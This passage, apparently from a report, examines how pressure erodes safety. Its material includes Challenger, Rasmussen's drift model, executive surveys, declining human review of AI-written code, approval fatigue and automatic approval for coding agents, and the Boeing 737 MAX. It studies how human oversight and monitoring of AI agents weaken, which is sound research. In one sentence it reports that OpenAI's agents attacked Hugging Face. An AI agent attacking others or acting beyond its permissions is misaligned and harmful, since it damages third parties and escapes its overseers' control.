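Normalisation of deviance resembles the false comfort people took from near misses in the experiments described earlier, but an organisation can make the mistake last longer. NASA's engineers officially recorded each decision to accept a risk, so a newcomer would have found an approved risk and no obvious reason to question it.

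Of the three reasons for giving later losses little weight, the Challenger case mostly fits misjudgement, since the managers believed that the joint would hold. But Vaughan argues that budget and schedule pressure had become so ordinary at NASA that people no longer noticed it affecting what evidence they accepted as good enough. A firm's incentives can therefore affect what it believes about a risk as well as how much it will pay to reduce it.

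### Drift towards an unseen boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, the workload becomes more than staff will bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pushes tend to move the work towards the accident boundary.

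Managers can tell from the accounts when bankruptcy is close, and staff complain when they have too much to do. But people often discover the boundary of safe operation only by crossing it. Safety campaigns push work back from that boundary, though Rasmussen thought their effect lasts only as long as the campaign.

Backup safeguards can make the boundary harder to see. Suppose a clerk and the bank's software both check the wholesaler's unusual payments, and each misses one bad payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one bad payment in a hundred gets through. The clerk then starts skimming and misses half, expecting that the software will keep the share that gets through to one in twenty. Meanwhile, the bank relies on the clerk in the same way and loosens the software to reduce false alarms, so the software also misses half. One bad payment in four now gets through, five times as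 many as the clerk or the bank expects.

Rasmussen saw this pattern in the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Separate groups made decisions about the ship's design, harbour, loading and timetable, and none of them could easily see how their choices combined. He doubted that more rules would prevent such accidents, because people under pressure adapt the rules too. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and give staff practice in working near it.

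Rasmussen's model is useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but it is hard to test because he offered no way to measure how far a firm is from the boundary. If a firm has an accident, one can say that it had drifted over the boundary, and if it doesn't, that it hasn't got there yet.

### The problem of hindsight

Warnings before an accident look clearer to people who know it happened than they did at the time. Baruch Fischhoff showed this effect of hindsight in 1975 by asking people to read about a nineteenth-century war and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more likely than those who weren't told how the war ended. A researcher who studies a disaster already knows which memo mattered, but the people involved also had hundreds of memos about problems that came to nothing. Since nearly every organisation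 departs from its own rules somewhere, anyone who looks for drift before an accident will probably find some.

To address this problem, Vaughan relied heavily on documents written before the accident and tried to reconstruct how each decision looked at the time, which is partly why she gave up her first theory. The other studies in this section are also less open to the objection. Repenning and Sterman studied one successful programme and one that failed, and neither involved a disaster. The statistical studies include firms and mines whether or not anything went badly wrong.

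Some of the warnings before Challenger were also clear without hindsight. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the earlier flights by temperature. All four flights with booster joints at 17°C or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 19°C or above. The forecast for the launch was close to freezing. The data were available beforehand, but nobody made this comparison in time. The discussion before the launch centred on flights with damage, and the pattern is hard to see in those flights alone.

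These replies give good reason to think that drift and normalisation happen, but they don't show how often the two end in disaster. Showing that would require equally detailed studies of organisations that accept similar deviations for decades without a serious accident, and far fewer such studies exist. A manager who recognises the pattern in a firm has good reason to investigate, but can't conclude from it that the firm will fail.

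### How far this applies to AI

None of these studies concerns AI, and firms that deploy AI agents share only some of the conditions they describe, but these include the timing that creates the capability trap. If the wholesaler cuts the hours that clerks spend checking its payments agent, it saves money at once, but uncorrected supplier records and outdated instructions then accumulate until the clerks spend their remaining hours chasing wrong payments. Software doesn't wear out as a machine does, but the agent still needs checking because fraudsters change their methods, suppliers change their bank details, and the developer may replace the underlying model.

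Recovery could be easier than in the factory. An engineer who corrects an agent's instructions can correct every copy at once, and automatic tests can run overnight without taking anyone away from production. Staff skill is harder to recover, like the worn machinery, because a firm that has lost its experienced clerks can't restore their skill by updating software.

Normalisation could happen much faster with AI agents. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch, whereas the wholesaler's agent makes that many payments in less than an hour. If it sometimes pays an invoice that matches no order, and those invoices usually turn out to be genuine, staff may soon stop treating the mismatch as a warning. The high volume of payments could also reveal a fault early, but only if someone reviews the mismatches that caused no loss. Anthropic found that experienced users more often let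 its coding agent run without approving each action. This could reflect either drift or well-founded trust, and usage figures alone can't distinguish them.

The results on cash probably apply less well to frontier developers, because the best funded of them lack time more than money. The firms Caskey and Ozel studied, which were trying to reach a target just within range, may be a better comparison for a developer with a release date to meet. But unions, injury insurance and government customers made accidents expensive for those firms, and a company whose agent harms someone else's customers may face no similar costs.

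Researchers can't yet repeat these studies for AI agents. American employers must log injuries under a common definition, but no equivalent log covers the mistakes of office agents across firms. Voluntary reports would have the same flaw as the airlines' incident reports, because the firm that records the most failures might be the one that looks hardest for them.

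## Surveys of executives and records of AI use in companies

Accident records can show that firms under pressure became less safe, but not what their managers were thinking. Researchers can survey managers to find out, but people may give flattering or mistaken answers. Records of what they did, such as software logs and hospital data, are a useful check.

### What finance chiefs would give up to meet a target

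Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed executives, most of them chief financial officers, at 401 firms. They asked what each company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. Eighty percent agreed that it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% that it might delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8% agreed that it might change accounting assumptions, although this would not harm the business itself. One executive explained that auditors can question a firm's accounting but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision.

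The survey also described a project with a 16% return at a company whose capital costs 12%. The project would add value, but it would take ten cents off the current quarter's earnings per share, which analysts expected to be $1.90.

| Earnings without the project | Earnings with the project | Average stated chance of going ahead | Executives certain to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% |
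| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% |

The project is equally good in every row, but executives were much less willing to start it if it would make the company miss the forecast. They were no more willing if the company would miss the forecast anyway. This doesn't fit well with Madsen's finding that airlines far below their profit goals were safer than airlines close to their goals. Perhaps executives dislike every extra cent of shortfall, or assume that a company doing so badly has no cash to spare.

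Seventy-eight percent of the executives would also give up some long-term value for smoother earnings, and most thought this was the right choice because investors punish surprises severely. One compared a missed target to seeing a cockroach, because people assume there are hundreds more behind the walls. This reasoning is close to Stein's model of underinvestment. But the stock market can't be the whole explanation, because the survey also reached 46 privately owned firms, and 86% of those that answered the question said they might cut discretionary spending too.

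Among unprofitable firms, 71% were willing to delay a project, compared with 51% of profitable ones. This fits Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence that firms short of cash have more injuries.

Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and the survey is more than twenty years old. The answers also describe what a company might do rather than what it did. But executives have little reason to invent unflattering behaviour, so the true shares could be higher. The survey didn't cover safety, and cutting an advertising campaign doesn't endanger anyone, though a firm could cut the testing and monitoring of an AI agent in the same way as maintenance.

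### How large are the gains so far?

Real companies seem to find it harder to gain from AI than the wholesaler in the earlier examples, which saves wages from the day its agent starts work.

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company had taken AI agents beyond the pilot stage in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. But 37% of all respondents said AI had added anything to their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before. Of those who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive.

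Companies also seem to have saved less than they expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents at companies using AI expected it to reduce the total workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had. A company that removes safeguards to get these savings may therefore accept the later risk without getting much of the gain.

These answers are opinions about profit rather than figures from company accounts, and McKinsey sells advice to companies that want more from AI. The change between the two years is more reliable than the figure for either year, because McKinsey asked much the same question in both. Employees may also be spending the time AI saves them on work that will raise profit later.

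Software development allows better measurement. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic completion of a line of code to agents that work alone.

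| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for colleagues to check) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

A manager would report a gain of 180% by counting commits but 30% by counting releases. Customers may have gained even less. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in their first three months did not. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use and measure quality only indirectly, through downloads and ratings.

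Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it.

Suppose that one stage of production initially depends equally on code and human review. At that elasticity, 2.8 times as much code with no extra review would raise the stage's output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if reviewers got through twice as many changes and there was 2.8 times as much code, output would rise by 127%. Once AI has made code abundant, a manager therefore has a lot to gain from faster review, and the easiest way to speed it up is to check less carefully.

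### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them completed within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. Developers don't seem to have reached the target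 by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in size.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The company relied on AI reviewers to make up much of the difference.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
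| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026. People commented on roughly 65 of them, up from 39, so reviewers were doing more work than before. But the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Some of the old human reviews may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have found the same errors.

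But these measures would miss damage that takes longer to appear. The check on bug fixes covered only the 14 days after a change, so it could not detect a security flaw that an attacker finds a year later. Engineers also learn how a system works by reading each other's changes, and the company may now have a lot of code that few of them understand. The company's target, pull requests per engineer, would not show either problem.

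The company had ideal conditions for fast adoption, including no limit on spending on AI tools, so few others are likely to have moved as quickly. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found similar changes in code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, where human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. Pull requests with signs of AI use were typically 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review than others. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so differences between contributors may explain it better than differences in how reviewers treat AI-written code.

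Review is even less common in open-source projects, where anyone can propose changes to the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) that AI agents wrote for popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code also got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true of changes made without AI. Many of these projects depend on volunteers, so the percentages are a poor guide to review in companies.

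### What companies say about their controls

Most figures on how companies control AI agents come from surveys by businesses that sell technology or advice. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than they needed, 79% reported that agents had created access routes that were hard to monitor, and only 22% applied their access rules consistently.

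Choi also cites a 2025 IBM finding that 97% of organisations reporting an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. The finding has no comparison group, so it is not strong evidence that poor controls cause incidents. Organisations without an incident may have lacked these controls just as often.

Other surveys make companies look more cautious. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a report by Infosys, which sells computer services, and HfS Research on 500 companies. Almost 60% said that their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. These answers can be accurate even if three in four companies give agents too many privileges. An agent that only matches invoices to orders may have permission to change suppliers'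 bank details because an engineer set it up by copying a clerk's account. Executives who are uneasy about broad access may not know that their agents already have it.

Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) covers research by Optro, a company with an AI governance business. Optro found that 58% of business leaders believed their controls were keeping pace with AI, while only 18% had active measures to reduce the risks. Nearly 30% of organisations had never tested for AI agent failures. Optro combined four surveys of people in several professions over 15 months, so the leaders who felt confident may not be the ones without safeguards, and the gap between the 58% and the 18% may not show overconfidence.

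Such surveys are weak evidence. The sponsor often sells a remedy for the problem it is measuring, and it writes the questions and chooses which answers to publish. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to take part. Terms such as "active measures" can mean many different things, and the sponsor usually has no way to check the answers. A survey that repeats the same question can still show change over time if the same sort of people answer each time.

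*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares survey results from July and August 2026 by the technology news site VentureBeat. VentureBeat asked respondents whether their organisation let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests, without a person's approval, or was working towards this within a year. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share in either group fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

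The survey can't show why the answers changed so much in a month. OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, which might have alarmed people. VentureBeat also recruited the July and August groups separately, and the 140 people who answered in August were readers and panel members who chose to take part. More of the August group had the final say over buying AI, though the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%.

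The comparison also looks less reliable because the share of respondents using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Companies rarely adopt new tools that quickly, so the July and August respondents probably differed in other ways as well. Spending plans hardly changed, with 31% in July and 30% in August naming human review as the reliability investment that would grow most. Companies may have become more cautious, but the size of the drop is doubtful.

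Among organisations that test agents and other AI features before releasing them, 61% said that at least one had passed its tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. The figure doesn't show how serious those failures were or how many releases went well. Even so, it is a good reason not to rely on automated tests alone when deciding what an agent may change.

### When approval becomes a habit

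Human approval can give a company little protection, because people who approve similar requests all day may stop reading them. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users did. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so Anthropic suggests that some users were simply changing the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product.

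The experienced users were also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026. Users in the most experienced group, with at least 750 sessions, must therefore have averaged about five a day. Those who had a bad experience with the agent may have left before reaching that many sessions. The higher rate therefore describes enthusiasts who stayed, and an average employee might use the same tool differently.

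Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Many seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead. That is often sensible for code, since a programmer can usually undo a bad change before release. It would work much less well for the wholesaler, because a payment may have left the account before a clerk notices a problem.

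Anthropic later made automatic approval the default on several plans. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justifies the change partly by noting that users approve 97% of the agent's requests, which suggests that manual review can become habitual.

The 97% approval rate can't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. A careful user might refuse all 10, along with 20 harmless ones. A user who refuses 30 at random would usually catch none of the harmful ones. Both approve 97% of the requests. To tell them apart, a company could insert requests it knows are harmful and count how many the user refuses.

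Anthropic also says that automatic approval did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers using automatic approval complete about 25% more pull requests. If manual review has become a formality, replacing it may reduce safety only slightly. But Anthropic sells the product. Customers also chose whether to use automatic approval, so teams that already worked faster may have been the first to adopt it.

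The wholesaler spends $200,000 a year on a clerk, whether the clerk reads each payment or just approves them all. The company's accounts and procedures look the same either way, so managers may not find out that the check has stopped working until it fails to stop a large fraud.

### Doctors without their software

People can also lose the ability to do the work themselves, a danger that the economic models assume but don't measure. Some of the first direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. One important measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

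*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had begun to use such software routinely. The researchers looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its true size could be from about 1.6 to 10.5 points.

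The Polish result is best treated as an early warning. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the patients examined without AI after the change may have been healthier, for example, or the season may have made a difference. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose much skill. They may have become used to waiting for the software's prompts and looked less carefully without them, in which case they might recover quickly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a trial based on Norwegian data, studies the same question prospectively, which suits it better than looking back at old records.

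If the fall was real, the individual doctors probably wouldn't have noticed it. Each performed an average of 34 examinations without AI in the later period, so a drop of 6 percentage points means finding adenomas in about eight patients instead of ten. A doctor's results could easily vary that much by chance. The patients wouldn't have complained either, because a missed adenoma can take years to become cancer. Researchers saw the fall only when they combined the results of all 19 doctors.

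A hospital that always has working software might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if the software finds more adenomas than doctors do alone. The loss matters when the software is unavailable, or when it misses something and the doctor no longer looks for it. The wholesaler relies on its clerks in the same two situations. To check whether they can still help, it could have them process some invoices without the agent each month, including a few fakes. It could then compare how many fakes they catch with how many they caught before the company adopted the agent.

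## The Boeing 737 MAX and its automatic flight control

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and all 346 people on board died. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

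The fullest account of Boeing's decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and test results that the report quotes are therefore better evidence than its judgements of blame.

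### Competition with Airbus

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was planning an entirely new aircraft. In the spring of 2011, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, after more than a decade of buying only from Boeing. Boeing decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead. An industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

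The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots.

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have been slow and expensive for airlines. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest used all its options. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12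 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have reduced those earnings by about 7% to 8%.

In 2013, Boeing's managers rejected a computer-based airspeed indicator because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. The minutes of a Boeing meeting that June recorded a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to check the design for the FAA agreed to the plan.

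### More authority, same safety analysis

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016, two of the programme's leaders approved a redesign that gave it more power at low speeds, because the MAX had to meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft behaves close to a stall. According to Indonesia's final accident report on the Lion Air crash (2019), MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time at low speed, but only about 0.6 degrees at high speed.

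Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The redesign gave MCAS more authority over the aircraft but did not change its autonomy, because MCAS had acted without a pilot's approval from the start. Despite the increase in authority, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two leaders who approved the change, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

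The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not told the FAA "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). But the inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, also concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process. It attributes a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS to gaps in the FAA's guidance.

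### Why one sensor seemed enough

The MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. MCAS used only one of them at a time. In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether this made MCAS vulnerable to a sensor failure, but Boeing kept the design.

Engineers give each possible failure a hazard rating, and the worse the rating, the rarer the failure must be. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, a major failure should happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. Boeing based its rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Indonesia's investigators concluded that this assumption led Boeing to judge a single sensor acceptable.

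If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, and a faulty sensor set off MCAS once every 100,000 flight hours, the fleet would have 30 false activations a year.

| Crews that recover | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|
| 999 in 1,000 | 33 years |
| 99 in 100 | 3 years and 4 months |
| 2 in 3 | About 5 weeks |

If MCAS activated only when both sensors agreed, a false activation would require both to fail at once. If each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, or once in more than 3,000 years. Real sensors can fail together, for example in ice, so the true improvement would be smaller. Even so, using both sensors would have made the aircraft's safety depend much less on how quickly pilots reacted.

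Boeing had evidence that pilots might react too slowly to an MCAS failure. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a failure within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and described the result as "catastrophic". One slow reaction does not show how most pilots would perform, but an airline pilot who had never heard of MCAS might well be slower than a test pilot. Boeing included the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it.

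After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety problem. A colleague did not think so, although he noted that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. This exchange resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA.

A warning that could have helped crews was supposed to appear on the pilots' display when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error kept it from working on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, decided to wait until 2020 to correct it, and did not tell airlines until after the first crash.

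### The flight before the crash

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew landed safely in Jakarta.

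A full report of this near miss could have saved the next flight. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabiliser's movement or the use of the switches. The next day, a different crew took off with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea.

On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. Of these three crews, only the one with an extra pilot recovered.

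### Why the aircraft kept flying

Days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA issued notices advising pilots how to respond if the nose unexpectedly went down. Neither notice named MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths, if nobody changed MCAS. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. Because the FAA expected Boeing to fix the problem, the relevant risk was a crash before the fix was ready, rather than 15 crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

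The calculation below assumes a fix in six months and uses three rough ways to estimate that chance.

| Method | Chance of a crash within six months |
|---|---|
| One crash in the first 17 months of service, continuing at the same rate | 30% |
| The FAA's 15 crashes, spread evenly over 30 years | 22% |
| The same, but with a tenth as many aircraft flying as the lifetime average | 2.5% |

The FAA's estimate implies about 190 deaths per crash, so the expected loss during those six months was about 5 to 70 lives. The advice to pilots should have reduced the risk, though nobody could be sure by how much.

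The cost of grounding the aircraft was much easier to see. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded MAXs, and American Airlines an estimated $50,000 a day on each of its 24. Over six months, that comes to about $630 million for these two airlines alone.

The FAA said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. A manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe before it enters service, but after the Lion Air crash the FAA seems to have wanted proof that the MAX was unsafe. Engineers had faced the same reversal the evening before the Challenger launch. The FAA's estimate may also have had little influence inside the agency. A year later, the agency's head of aviation safety told the House committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details.

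Investors did not seem worried either, although they did not have the FAA's estimate. Boeing's share price was $383 shortly before the first crash and $440 nine days before the second.

The Ethiopian aircraft crashed three months after the FAA made its estimate. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Aviacionaldia's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021), partly because investigators found further safety problems. If the MAX had kept flying for that long at the original crash rate, the chance of another crash would have been about 70%. People who expected a quick fix had therefore underestimated how long passengers would be exposed to the risk.

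### Costs avoided and costs incurred

By January 2020, Boeing estimated its losses from the crashes and grounding at nearly $19 billion. The most it could have owed Southwest for simulator training was about 2% of that.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Southwest discount that Boeing hoped to avoid | $200 million to $391 million |
| People killed in the two crashes | 346 |
| Boeing's losses by January 2020 | Nearly $19 billion |
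| Boeing's settlement with prosecutors in 2021 | Over $2.5 billion |
| Boeing's further deal with prosecutors in 2025 | $1.1 billion |

The amounts should not be added together, because most of the 2021 settlement was compensation for airlines, which Boeing had probably already counted. The table also omits the roughly $7 billion that Boeing saved by not designing a new aircraft. Boeing could have connected MCAS to both sensors and still kept that saving.

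On these figures, avoiding simulator training was worth the risk to Boeing only if it raised the chance of a $19 billion loss by less than about 2 percentage points. US regulators valued a prevented death at roughly $10 million at the time, so counting the 346 deaths would add about $3.5 billion to the loss and lower the limit only to about 1.7 points. If Boeing had understood the risk, it would therefore have had good financial reasons to be careful, even without counting the value of the lives lost. This makes misjudgement a better explanation than indifference to other people's losses, at least for the company as a whole.

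The balance of short-term gains and long-term risks was different for individual managers than for Boeing. Boeing awarded Teal restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016 as thanks for keeping to the schedule. He left his post in March 2017 and the programme's general manager left his in April 2018, both before the first crash. But both men moved to other senior jobs at Boeing, so a disaster could still damage their careers.

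### The criminal case

US prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to take the company to trial if it paid a settlement and improved its compliance with fraud laws. In 2024, they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by a lawyer for victims' families, links this decision to a panel coming off another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

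The Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025. Boeing agreed instead to pay victims' families $444.5 million, pay a $243.6 million fine, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The families' share is about $1.3 million per victim, on top of earlier compensation. O'Connor did not think the deal served the public interest, but he dismissed the charge in November because he found that he had no power to refuse.

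Prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted Boeing, according to Yamat in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*. They had some reason to worry, because a jury had acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the criminal case in March 2026 and refused the families a rehearing in May, according to Curley (2026) in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction over the crashes.

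A civil jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports. Insurers may bear part of Boeing's losses, though its coverage for that crash is in dispute.

### Boeing's defence

Boeing has a reasonable argument that it followed the rules. A draft FAA review in February 2019 found no violations in how Boeing had certified MCAS, and Boeing told the House committee that it had no duty to share the documents containing the ten-second result. The four-second assumption also came from FAA guidance. The committee replied that the rules need to change if a compliant aircraft model can crash twice in five months, which can be true even if Boeing followed them.

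Boeing also maintained that MCAS did not change what pilots needed to know. Pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved without a command, and the cutout switches used in that procedure worked on the flight before the Lion Air crash. Maintenance failures contributed to the crash too. The FAA later closed the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and investigators found that the mechanic's photographs of the repair showed a different aircraft.

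The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was part of the cause of the Ethiopian crash, but argued in 2022 that the crew could have saved the aircraft by following existing procedures. The captain had over 5,500 hours on 737s, although he had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. The first officer had only 207 hours on 737s.

Better maintenance or a faster response might have prevented either crash, but manufacturers know that mechanics make mistakes and that airlines employ pilots of varying ability. The Lion Air captain and first officer each had more than 4,000 hours on 737s and still lost control. Boeing had also removed from the manual the information that would have explained what was happening.

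Boeing has since changed the features it once defended. The new MCAS compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and in January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for MAX pilots. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, during testing of the new version, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### What the case can show about motive

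The 2013 minutes are direct evidence of the motive for one decision. They show that employees wanted to play down MCAS partly to avoid extra costs and training. Few of the statistical studies described earlier have evidence this good.

The evidence is much weaker for the decision to rely on one sensor. Boeing was under pressure to save money, and in 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from planned testing of the aircraft's electronics. But the committee's findings include no document showing that anyone rejected a second sensor because of its cost. If his account is accurate, Teal, the chief project engineer, never weighed the savings from a single sensor against the risk, because he did not know that MCAS used only one.

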